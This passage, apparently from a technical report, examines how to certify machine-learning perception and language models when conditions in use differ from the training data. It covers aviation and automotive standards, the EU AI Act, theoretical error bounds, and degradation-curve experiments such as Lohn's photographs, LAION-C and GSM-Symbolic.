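For each image property that may vary, the report recommends finding out which values to expect and accept, and how changes might affect the system's function. Engineers should then add the property to the domain and make sure the data cover it. The report doesn't specify how to describe the effects of changes, but measuring them would give engineers a degradation curve for each property.

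Some engineers have proposed treating the network as an untrusted component and relying on a monitor. In one design for automated taxiing, a network finds the runway centreline, and a monitor can stop the aircraft if any of three checks fails. The first check compares the aircraft's position with satellite and inertial navigation, the second compares the network's answer with that of a conventional vision program, and the third looks for unfamiliar images.

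Cima and colleagues accept that this can be a valid solution, but object to it as a general approach. A taxiing aircraft can stop easily, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. For harder tasks, recognising danger may need a monitor as complex as the network, and engineers would then have to show that the monitor is reliable. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, not make the network succeed more often. They prefer to provide guarantees for the network itself and to give a high assurance level to the combination of network, tracking software and OOD monitor.

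The objections are convincing, but the alternative still depends on the monitor, because the guarantees hold only while the inputs match the development data. If the monitor misses a moderate shift, neither the monitor nor the guarantees show how much the network's error rate will rise.

### The EU AI Act, cars and medical devices

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must also make these systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in the systems' operating environment.

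Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. A provider could comply by warning that fog reduces accuracy, without measuring by how much. The Act does not specify which robustness test to use, and Article 15 does not require a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

The high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Amendments in 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. For aircraft, the requirements take effect through aviation rules such as those EASA is drafting.

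ISO 21448, the main road-vehicle standard on this subject, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sunlight prevents it from detecting a pedestrian. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Like the overall error rate R from the previous section, this approach concerns the total risk in use. The standard does not require developers to show how performance changes with distance from the training data.

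ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the automotive safety standards to AI components. Under it, developers may need to set requirements for robustness and the ability to generalise, and should support their safety claims with a structured argument. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also calls for such an argument. The developer has to explain how the vehicle will detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD) and what it will do next, and has to track measurements in service that could show the argument to be wrong. Both leave most numerical targets to the developer.

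In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends testing on data independent of the development data, reporting results for relevant subgroups, and planning how to monitor performance after release. If a manufacturer reports accuracy separately for each hospital or scanner type, a reviewer can see how far it falls from one to another. Outside aviation, this guidance probably comes closest to asking for the size of that fall. But hospitals have no natural ordering by distance from the training data, so the results do not form a curve of performance against distance, and they may be a poor guide to performance at a hospital unlike those tested.

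### Testing the whole domain instead

A developer could try to avoid having to measure performance in unfamiliar conditions by keeping the system inside a domain that testers have covered completely. In a certification case study on runway detection, for example, the developers train the network on every runway the aircraft will use and certify it on separate real images.

Limiting the claim to listed runways removes a large source of shift. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, the test runways were new to the network, and it was wrong on about a fifth of the images. An airline knows which runways it flies to, so it doesn't need a network that recognises any others. The approach also fits EASA's guidance, under which test data should ideally be real and must not share any data points with the training data. The guidance does not require the test runways to be absent from the training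 set. Testing on runways used in training would be a serious flaw if the manufacturer claimed that the network works on new runways, but it is reasonable if the claim covers only the listed ones.

Complete coverage requires many tests, though. Suppose the airline uses 50 runways and wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% at each. By the 3/p rule, testers need about 300 independent approaches without an error at each runway, or 15,000 in all. To get the same assurance separately for clear weather, rain, haze and snow, they need 60,000. Pooling the results would require fewer approaches but would support a claim only about the average error rate, which could be below 1% even if the rate at one runway were much higher.

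The runways will also change after certification as airports resurface them, repaint markings, replace lights and put up buildings nearby. When the airline adds a destination, the manufacturer has to collect new images, retrain the network and show again that it works. For other tasks, no complete list of cases exists. For example, a system that detects nearby aircraft cannot train on every aircraft in every position against every background.

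Engineers might define the operational design domain (ODD) from their data by taking the lowest and highest value of each parameter and including everything between them. If the data for two parameters fill a circle when plotted, they cover about 79% of the square around it. With ten parameters, data that fill the ten-dimensional equivalent of a circle take up only about 0.25% of the box around them. Nearly all of the ODD would consist of combinations that never occur in the data, even though each value on its own is within the range of the data.

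EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, which lets engineers exclude some of the empty corners of the domain. It also suggests dividing the domain into small cells and counting the data points in each. Neither method helps with a parameter that nobody has listed, and EASA notes that engineers cannot codify every image background. It concludes that they must judge completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert work.

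EASA also lets manufacturers narrow the ODD to the conditions in which the model performs well enough. This is sensible, since a smaller domain with good performance is safer than a larger one without it. But if engineers draw the boundary around the test images that the model got right and then report its score on those same images, the score will be too high, so they need new images to check the final boundary. The aircraft may also still fly into the excluded conditions, and the rest of the system then has to handle them.

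The US National Academies' 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems distinguishes reliability, robustness and resilience. EASA's glossary defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under specified conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in all foreseeable conditions, and resilience means continuing to operate after an error or fault. By these definitions, the runway approach mainly provides evidence of reliability, and provides evidence of robustness only if the tested domain includes every foreseeable condition.

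The National Academies study identifies testing as needing more research, and leaves open whether anyone can bound the degree of shift a system will encounter. With a reliable bound, testers would need to measure degradation only up to that point. Some shifts are already bounded. For example, airlines' minimum visibility rules for landing limit how much fog a runway camera has to handle, as long as crews follow the rules and the reported visibility is right. It is much less clear how to limit changes to the runway's surroundings, or even what unit to measure them in.

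## What theory can guarantee about untested conditions

The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for assume that operation resembles the training data. Researchers have also proved results for when it does not, but in place of the missing tests, these rely on an assumption about how the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q are related. A certifier who relies on such a result has to believe that assumption.

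### The Ben-David bound

The classic result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model f that chooses between two answers,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(f) is the error on familiar inputs, which a held-out test estimates.

The middle term, ½ d(P, Q), is half the divergence between the two populations. It equals the largest gap between how often two models disagree with each other on P and how often they disagree on Q, over all possible pairs of models of the type the developers are using. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the right answers, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled pictures.

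The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint predictor's error rates on P and Q. The best joint predictor is the single model for which this sum is lowest.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. The error of f on Q is at most the error of the best joint predictor on Q plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher on Q than on P. On P, the models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors on P.

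λ covers concept shift, as in the earlier example of runways with a closure cross. If they make up 10% of the pictures in both populations, any fixed answer to those pictures is wrong on one side or the other, so λ is at least 0.1.

Calculating λ requires the error of the best joint predictor on Q, which can't be measured without labelled pictures from Q. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would hardly need the bound. In their experiment, they assumed λ was negligible. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), bounds of this kind usually include such a term.

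The divergence causes a different problem because it depends on every pair of models, not just the one that will be deployed. Suppose a new camera gives every picture a faint tint. A flexible type of network almost certainly includes two models that agree on all the old pictures and disagree on all the tinted ones. Then ½ d(P, Q) is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%, even if the tint doesn't change f's output.

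The full theorem also adds a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. Ben-David and colleagues studied classifiers that use 1,600 words and word pairs to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. For samples of that size, the correction at 95% confidence is about 9.7, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything, since an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the correction to 0.01 would take about 12 billion reviews of each type.

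They used the theory to rank shifts instead. They trained a classifier to tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of another. The more easily it could do so, the more errors a separate sentiment classifier tended to make when it was trained on one type and used on the other. A tester could use the same method to decide which airports to test first, but not to get an error rate for any of them.

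Later bounds have similar problems. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) found that 22 of the 25 bounds they listed contain a term that nobody can estimate without labels from Q. None of the 25 original papers had calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for networks that read digits and chest X-rays, and all four came out above 100%, even though the tests were designed to satisfy the usual assumptions.

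Breitholtz and Johansson tightened some of the bounds by measuring from a different starting point. Bounds of this type grow with the distance between the network's starting weights and its final weights, and random starting weights are very far from the final ones. So they first trained the network briefly on part of the data, measured the distance from the resulting weights, and calculated the bound on the rest of the data. The tightest bound without any unknown terms used importance weighting.

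### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting estimates the error on Q from labelled examples of P, by counting each example more or less according to how common it is in use. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input x in the two populations, then

R_Q(f) = E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · loss ],

where E_P is the average over P, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a runway network is wrong on 1% of clear pictures and 8% of foggy ones. On a test set with 10% fog, its error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. The airline expects 50% fog, so each foggy picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clear picture a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In 1,000 test pictures, the network makes 9 mistakes in clear weather and 8 in fog. The weighted count is 9 × 0.56 + 8 × 5 ≈ 45, so the estimated error in use is 4.5%.

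This calculation is the same as the one for Lohn's grades, with types of weather as the grades. It is probably the most useful of these results for an airline, because it needs no labelled pictures from the new route.

Reweighting cannot estimate the error on snowy pictures if the test set has none, because the denominator of q(x)/p(x) is zero for them. Suppose 5% of pictures in use show snow, 45% are clear and 50% are foggy. If the clear and foggy pictures contribute 4.45 percentage points to the overall error, snow could add anything from 0 to 5 points. The most a certifier can conclude is that the error is between 4.45% and 9.45%.

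A condition that is present but rare in the test set still gives a poor estimate. If only ten of the thousand pictures were foggy, instead of a hundred, each would have a weight of about 50, and one more mistake on a foggy picture would raise the estimated error rate by five percentage points.

The certifier also has to assume that the shift is a covariate shift, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can verify this. The coarse weights in the example also require the fog in the test pictures to match the fog on the new route. If the pictures show light mist and the route has dense fog, the 8% no longer applies. Engineers can in principle avoid this problem by weighting each picture separately, but then they have to estimate a ratio of frequencies for inputs made of hundreds of thousands of numbers.

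*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that importance weighting can do worse than assuming no change when the belief behind it is wrong. The study used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service, partly from how much they listen, and simulated two causes of a fall in recorded listening. When the service had more inactive customers, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) to within 0.01 on average, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. When a software fault recorded zero activity for half the customers, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by only 0.09, because the weighting treated active listeners whose records were missing as people who had stopped listening.

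### Why unlabelled data are not enough

That failure is an instance of a general result. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that without assumptions about the shift or the model, nobody can determine a model's accuracy on Q from labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q, even with unlimited amounts of both.

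At the extremes, the right answers for any set of new pictures could all match the model's answers or all differ from them. The model's accuracy on the same pictures could therefore be 100% or 0%.

The problem remains when both worlds are plausible. Suppose half the pictures in the labelled data show a runway. A long pale strip appears in 90% of the runway pictures and in 30% of the others, some of which show roads. The model answers "runway" whenever it finds a strip, so it is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the strip is the only feature a picture can have. A strip appears in 60% of the labelled pictures but only 36% of the new, unlabelled ones.

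This could be covariate shift. If so, a picture with a strip would still show a runway 75% of the time, and a picture without a strip would still show a runway 12.5% of the time. The model's error would be 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.

It could also be label shift, with runways in only 10% of the new pictures. The share of strips would again be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, but the error would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.

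So the model has become either better or worse, and the unlabelled pictures are equally consistent with both possibilities. Garg and colleagues analyse a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and prove that no classifier has the same error in both cases, so any method that estimates the error correctly in one case is wrong in the other. They acknowledge that this also applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence.

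The theorem rules out a method that works for every shift, but it allows one that works for a shift whose cause is known. For example, an airline that has moved to a foggier route has good reason to assume covariate shift. A few labels can also help. If a certifier knew that one of the two runway stories was true, labelling about 20 new pictures that contain strips would nearly always show which one, because about 15 of them would show runways in the first story and about 5 in the second.

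### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the idea of measuring disagreement but apply it only to the model under test. For another classifier g, let Δ(f, g) be the rate at which f and g disagree on Q minus the rate at which they disagree on P. If g is the true labelling, disagreement with g is just error, so

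R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f, truth).

Nobody knows the true labelling on Q, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a deliberately hostile stand-in, the critic. They train the critic to agree with f on familiar pictures and to contradict it as often as possible on the new ones. The critic is a simple (linear) classifier that works from the features or the final scores computed by f. The bound is then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(f, critic) + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)],

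where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of examples, δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample, and the first two terms on the right are measurements on those examples.

The certifier has to assume that the network is wrong no more often than the critic disagrees with it. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chooses the right answers to make a particular network fail. If even a critic trained to disagree with the network can do so on only 10% of the new pictures, the network is probably not wrong on 40% of them. It still could be, if the right answers depend on something that the network's features leave out.

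The bound also assumes that one labelling is correct for both populations. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD* (short for "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy", not operational design domain), show that without this assumption the bound includes λ again and so requires labels. They also tighten the bound by discouraging the critic from contradicting the model on new pictures that look like familiar ones, but this requires the further assumption that the model is no worse on such pictures after deployment than before.

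Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image collections, with shifts that included new styles of picture, blur and other damage, and different hospitals. With δ set at 1%, the version that used the network's final scores gave a valid upper limit on the error in 98.9% of cases. Four methods that only estimate accuracy gave error estimates at or above the true error in 12% to 30% of cases. The limits were imprecise, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Using all the network's features made every limit valid but raised that average to 28 points.

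These figures exclude networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which adjust a network's features until the old and new pictures are hard to tell apart. A critic that uses such features can't easily treat the two groups differently, so the discrepancy looks small whether or not the network is right. For these networks, only 75% of the limits based on final scores were valid. A certifier would therefore need to know how the developers trained the network.

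*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in how the method trains the critic. A computer can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so Rosenfeld and Garg maximise a smoother quantity instead. The paper proves that with more than two possible answers, this can miss the critic with the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data, which makes the limit too low. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift, the paper's corrected version found at least as large a discrepancy as the original.

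Even with the correction, the limits failed more often than stated when δ was small, and a safety case would use small values of δ. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported failure rates at or below δ. Some of the difference may arise because Marchant and colleagues included domain-adversarial networks in their experiments.

The last term in the bound is also a problem for critical systems. Even if f made no mistakes on P and the critic found no discrepancy, supporting an error rate of 0.0001 with δ at 1% would require over a billion examples from each population.

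### Guarantees for every distribution within a set distance

Some certificates use no data from Q. They give the worst error that the model could have on any distribution within a chosen distance of P. Earlier versions mostly used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data to turn one population into the other. They require a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, which is hard to calculate for a large network. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid this by using the Hellinger distance,

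H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x))),

which is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. Here x stands for a picture together with its right answer, so the certificate covers changes in the right answers as well. It treats the model as a black box, and Weber and colleagues applied it to full-sized ImageNet classifiers.

For error rates, their formula simplifies to

R_Q(f) ≤ (√(e(1 − s)) + √(s(1 − e)))², with s = 1 − (1 − H²)²,

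where e is the error on P. (A further correction allows for estimating e from a sample.)

In the fog example, moving from 10% to 50% fog gives a distance of about 0.32 and s = 0.2. With e = 1.7%, the certified limit is 31%, while the true error is 4.5%. The formula can't give a lower limit, because some shifts of that size would produce an error of 31% by making specifically the pictures the network gets wrong more common. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance doesn't depend on whether the change affected difficult pictures, so the certificate has to allow for the worst case.

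Relative to the original error rate, the limit grows even faster for very reliable models. If the fog only doubles, from 10% to 20%, the distance is about 0.1. A network with an error rate of 0.01% would then have a certified limit of about 2.3%, more than 200 times as high.

Unlike importance weighting, the certificate covers snow. If snowy pictures replace 5% of the original mix, the distance is about 0.16, and the certificate guarantees that the network with 1.7% error on the original mix will have at most 12% error on the new one, however badly it handles snow.

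The certifier has to assume that the deployment distribution will stay within the chosen distance, which is hard to justify in advance. Weather records give the distance between two mixes of weather, but this is only a minimum for the distance between the two sets of pictures, because any other difference between them can only increase it. A new lens that leaves a mark on every picture would bring the distance to 1, even if the mark were harmless, and at that distance the certificate guarantees nothing.

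### Covariate shift when some outcomes are missing

The methods above assume that the labelled data are a fair sample of P. In medicine they often are not, because hospitals record a test result only when a doctor has ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends importance weighting to this case. The aim is to estimate how a model developed at one hospital will perform at another, using patient details from both but outcomes from only some patients at the first.

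Let D be 1 if a patient's outcome is on record and 0 if it isn't, and let π(x) be the chance that a patient with details x has a recorded outcome. Then

R_Q(f) = E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · (D/π(x)) · loss ].

Suppose doctors at the first hospital tested only one in five young patients, and young patients are twice as common at the second. Each young patient with a result then counts 5 × 2 = 10 times.

Large weights like this make an estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston use double machine learning, which combines the weights with a second prediction. They train a model to predict the loss of f from a patient's details, average its predictions over the patients at the new hospital, and use the weighted outcomes to correct its mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the predicted losses, so if each is off by about 10%, the final estimate is off by only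 about 1%.

A certifier has to believe four things:

- Among patients with the same recorded details, doctors' decisions to test had nothing to do with the outcome.
- Patients with the same details have the same risks at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the first hospital had some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient at the second hospital is too rare at the first.

Researchers can use data to partly check the last two, which are versions of the snow problem. They can't directly test the first two, and the first seems especially doubtful in intensive care, where a doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that no database records.

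Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of over 200,000 admissions to American intensive-care units. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three others, where patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In one experiment, they kept the real patient details but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error, and made outcomes scarcer for older patients. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. On overall error, which also counts random variation, a method that corrected only one of the two problems did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

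Further simulations each broke one assumption. The estimator performed fairly well when some kinds of patients were unlikely to be tested or were rare at the first hospital. Its bias grew with the size of the violation when a hidden factor influenced both testing and outcomes, or when patients with the same details had different risks at the two hospitals.

The study also used real outcomes from four kinds of laboratory test, including one for heart failure and one for low blood oxygen. For the heart-failure test, ignoring the change of patients gave a much lower error estimate at two of the hospitals than the study's method did. This shows that the correction matters, but not that it is accurate, because nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered. Before adopting the model, a hospital could order the test for a few hundred randomly chosen patients and estimate the error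 there directly, without any of the four assumptions.

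## Experiments that alter test inputs in measured steps

All the guarantees described above depend on an assumption about how the conditions in use differ from the training data. Testers can avoid this assumption by creating the difference themselves. They take inputs with known correct answers, alter them by a controlled amount and count the model's mistakes.

Let T_s be an alteration of strength s, such as a blur s pixels wide. With n labelled test inputs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the accuracy of a model f at strength s is

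a(s) = (number of inputs for which f(T_s(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / n.

Plotting the error rate, 1 − a(s), against the strength of the alteration, s, gives the degradation curve. The performance degradation at s is the drop in accuracy, a(0) − a(s). The test inputs don't need new labels, because a blurred image of a runway still shows a runway. The tester has therefore produced a covariate shift of known kind and size, as long as the alteration isn't strong enough to hide the correct answer.

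### Lohn's photographs

Lohn drew 1,000 pictures at random from ImageNet and altered them in ten ways, each at ten strengths. The alterations were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch, and many small patches covering about the same share of the picture as the large one. Five well-known networks from 2014–2016 (VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception V3, Xception and ResNet-50) then classified all 100 altered sets without retraining, producing half a million predictions.

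For most alterations, the strengths ranged from a change that people would just notice to one that would make the task difficult but still possible for them. Speckle noise and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) were much harder for the networks than they would be for people, so Lohn used a milder range for those two. The steepness of different curves therefore can't be compared directly.

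Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly linearly and then levelled off far above chance. Most of the other alterations reduced accuracy to lower levels, some gradually and some more suddenly.

With one large patch, accuracy held up at first and then fell faster and faster. That shape is partly an artefact, as Lohn points out, because the side of the patch grew in equal steps, so halfway along the scale it covered only a quarter of its final area. With many small patches, accuracy fell steadily from the start and then levelled off. At each step the two versions covered about the same share of the picture, yet all five networks did worse with the small patches. Falling snow may therefore be worse for a camera than a lump of mud on the lens that blocks the same share of the view. A tester who recorded only the share of the picture covered would miss this difference.

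The ranking of the networks also depended on the alteration. The two VGG networks performed relatively well under changes in brightness, and Inception and Xception performed relatively well under noise. Inception did badly when Lohn brightened or darkened the pictures, but Xception, a similar network, performed more like ResNet-50. A network's good result on one alteration is weak evidence about how it will perform on another, or how a similar network will perform.

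### Accents and noise

For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from Baidu. Its developers had tested it and human transcribers on ten sets of recordings. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read: Wall Street Journal 1992 | 3.10 | 5.03 |
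| Read: Wall Street Journal 1993 | 4.42 | 8.08 |
| Read: LibriSpeech, clean | 5.15 | 5.83 |
| Read: LibriSpeech, other | 12.73 | 12.69 |
| Accented: American and Canadian | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| Accented: Commonwealth | 14.85 | 8.15 |
| Accented: European | 18.44 | 12.76 |
| Accented: Indian | 22.89 | 22.15 |
| Noisy: real noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |
| Noisy: simulated noise | 42.55 | 31.33 |

The machine matched or beat people on read speech and did worse than they did on all the accented and noisy sets, though only slightly worse on Indian accents. Lohn describes the machine's decline as gradual and comparable in size to the human one. That seems generous, because between clean LibriSpeech and real noise the machine's error rate rose by 16 percentage points and the human rate by 6.

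The ten collections also have different speakers and texts, so they can't show whether errors rise smoothly as noise increases. Some may not have been out-of-distribution. Lohn notes that the training data may have included the same accents, and noise similar to the simulated kind.

### How gradual is the fall?

Lohn concludes that AI is less brittle than its reputation suggests, because performance declines smoothly outside the training distribution. This fairly describes the average accuracy of these networks under most of these alterations, but there are several reasons not to extend it to a safety-critical system.

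Average accuracy can fall smoothly even when the network fails abruptly on each picture. Suppose each picture has a breaking point, a strength of blur beyond which the network gets it wrong. Then the accuracy a(s) is the share of pictures whose breaking point lies above s, and it declines gradually as long as the breaking points are spread out. An airline with a thousand flights a day would see this gradual decline, but the crew of one aircraft approaching a runway in thickening fog could see the network go from right to wrong within seconds.

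A small fall in accuracy can mean a large rise in errors. If an error rate goes from 0.01% to 1%, errors increase a hundredfold, which matters for a system that has to meet a failure rate, but accuracy drops by less than one percentage point. That drop would be invisible on Lohn's charts, where each point is based on 1,000 pictures and the sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%.

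To compare networks with people, Lohn relied on a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues instead of testing people on the altered photographs. The study tested people and three networks on twelve kinds of image damage, and people did better on nearly all of them. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on damaged pictures. These networks beat people on the exact kind of damage they had trained on, but did very badly on other kinds. Even training on salt-and-pepper noise didn't prepare a network for another kind of random noise.

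So the curve depends on what the model has already seen, which became a serious problem for the field's standard test.

### When the damage is already in the training data

Hendrycks and Dietterich released that test, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to ImageNet pictures at five levels. These distortions were all new to a network trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. Recent models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blurred, snowy and badly compressed photographs are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found close matches for ImageNet-C's distortions in LAION-400M, a widely used collection of web pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may now mean only that the model was trained on similar distortions.

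Their replacement has six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it as bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five levels to 4,368 pictures in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair.

To check that LAION-C was further from the training data than ImageNet-C, the LAION-C paper used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of pictures are in the average and spread of their features. LAION-C was about 70 from the web collection and ImageNet-C about 40. The paper also cites the lower scores on LAION-C as evidence, but this is weaker, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar.

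The best model averaged 67.5%. The best of 19 human volunteers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, scored 55.2%, and the average volunteer scored 47.0%. ResNet-50, one of the designs Lohn had tested, scored 19.9%. Li, Klein and colleagues see the best model's lead over people as a reversal from a few years earlier, when people were far ahead.

Some of the models' lead may come from clues that people ignore. In one distortion, small patches from other pictures hid between 66% and 92% of the object, and the best model scored 53.4%, against 35.7% for the best volunteer. The researchers suspect that the models were using the visible background. A runway network that did the same might use the surrounding fields to report a runway that wasn't visible.

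They also retrained one large network on pictures with the six distortions, to check that the altered pictures still contained enough information to classify. Its accuracy on the vertical-line pictures changed as follows:

| Level of distortion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining (%) | 79.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 19.4 |
| After retraining (%) | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 |

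The steep curve became almost flat. A manufacturer who knew which fog simulator the certifier used could flatten its curve in the same way, without necessarily improving the network's performance in other fog. A certifier therefore can't interpret a curve without knowing whether the training data contained the same alteration.

LAION-C has a different drawback for certification. Its distortions were chosen for their rarity, so they have almost no weight in Lohn's sum of frequency times error rate. An aircraft camera, for example, will never record a scene as a mosaic of other photographs. The test is better understood as a stand-in for unexpected conditions, and it is not known whether a model that handles mosaics would also handle volcanic ash.

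### A scale based on human difficulty

Level 3 of one distortion isn't inherently comparable to level 3 of another, and the steps within a distortion can be uneven. In LAION-C's checkerboard distortion, which lightens and darkens alternate squares, the same large network's accuracy fell from 90.7% at level 4 to 56.6% at level 5 before retraining. The sharp drop may partly reflect a larger step in the distortion, since brightness changed by 125–150 units at level 4 and 150–255 at level 5.

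Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put different distortions on one scale by measuring how hard people find them. Their score for a distorted set is

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u.

Here l_d and l_u are people's average accuracies on the distorted and undistorted pictures, after converting each accuracy p to ln[p/(1 − p)], and s_u is the standard deviation for the undistorted pictures. Suppose people get 95% of ordinary pictures right and 80% of blurred ones, and s_u is 0.4. The converted accuracies are 2.94 and 1.39, so Δ is about −3.9. Distortions with the same Δ count as equally far outside the training distribution, even if they look very different.

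They applied this to an existing set of results for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people tested on each. They used a statistical model to sort the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than guessing, so they left it out when comparing models.

They then measured how often models and people failed on the same pictures and chose the same wrong answers. On near pictures, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another. On far pictures, the vision transformers' errors were more human-like. Models trained on both pictures and text did well on near and far pictures, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

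Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as a good sign because they are easier to predict. But such errors can also weaken redundancy, since a pilot who misreads the same pictures as the network is a poor backup for it. Results on mild distortions would have given the wrong ranking for severe ones.

A scale that grades distance by human difficulty is better for comparing models than for predicting where any one of them will fail. On LAION-C's checkerboard pictures, the best volunteer scored 63.4% and the best model 98.6%. A certifier using this scale would have placed those pictures far from the training data, even though the best model classified nearly all of them correctly.

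### Altered questions for language models

Testers apply the same design to language models by changing questions in ways that should not affect how to solve them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a popular primary-school-level test, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They produced 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

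They also made problems harder in steps by adding conditions. One problem asks for the price of a phone call that gets cheaper after ten minutes. The next version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and the one after that adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition. Unlike blurring a photograph, adding conditions requires more arithmetic, which would make the problems harder for anyone. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drop. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that padding the questions to the length of the first extended version lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

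Adding a remark that had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy the most, by as much as 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers. Their statistical method accounted for the shared difficulty of the 50 versions of each question. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.

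They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. Once they allowed for this, the change in performance was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Performance may still have fallen for those four, since 100 original questions give only a rough baseline. But if the alteration also makes the arithmetic harder, the curve no longer has a single known cause. Agreement among many models does little to resolve this, because they all answered the same flawed questions.

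Testing on random versions can also make a model look too robust. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched each template for the names and numbers that a model would find hardest, and found performance drops up to five times as large as with random choices. Random versions give a closer estimate of the average error rate in use, if real questions vary in a similar way, while the search shows how high the error rate could be on an unlucky or hostile selection.

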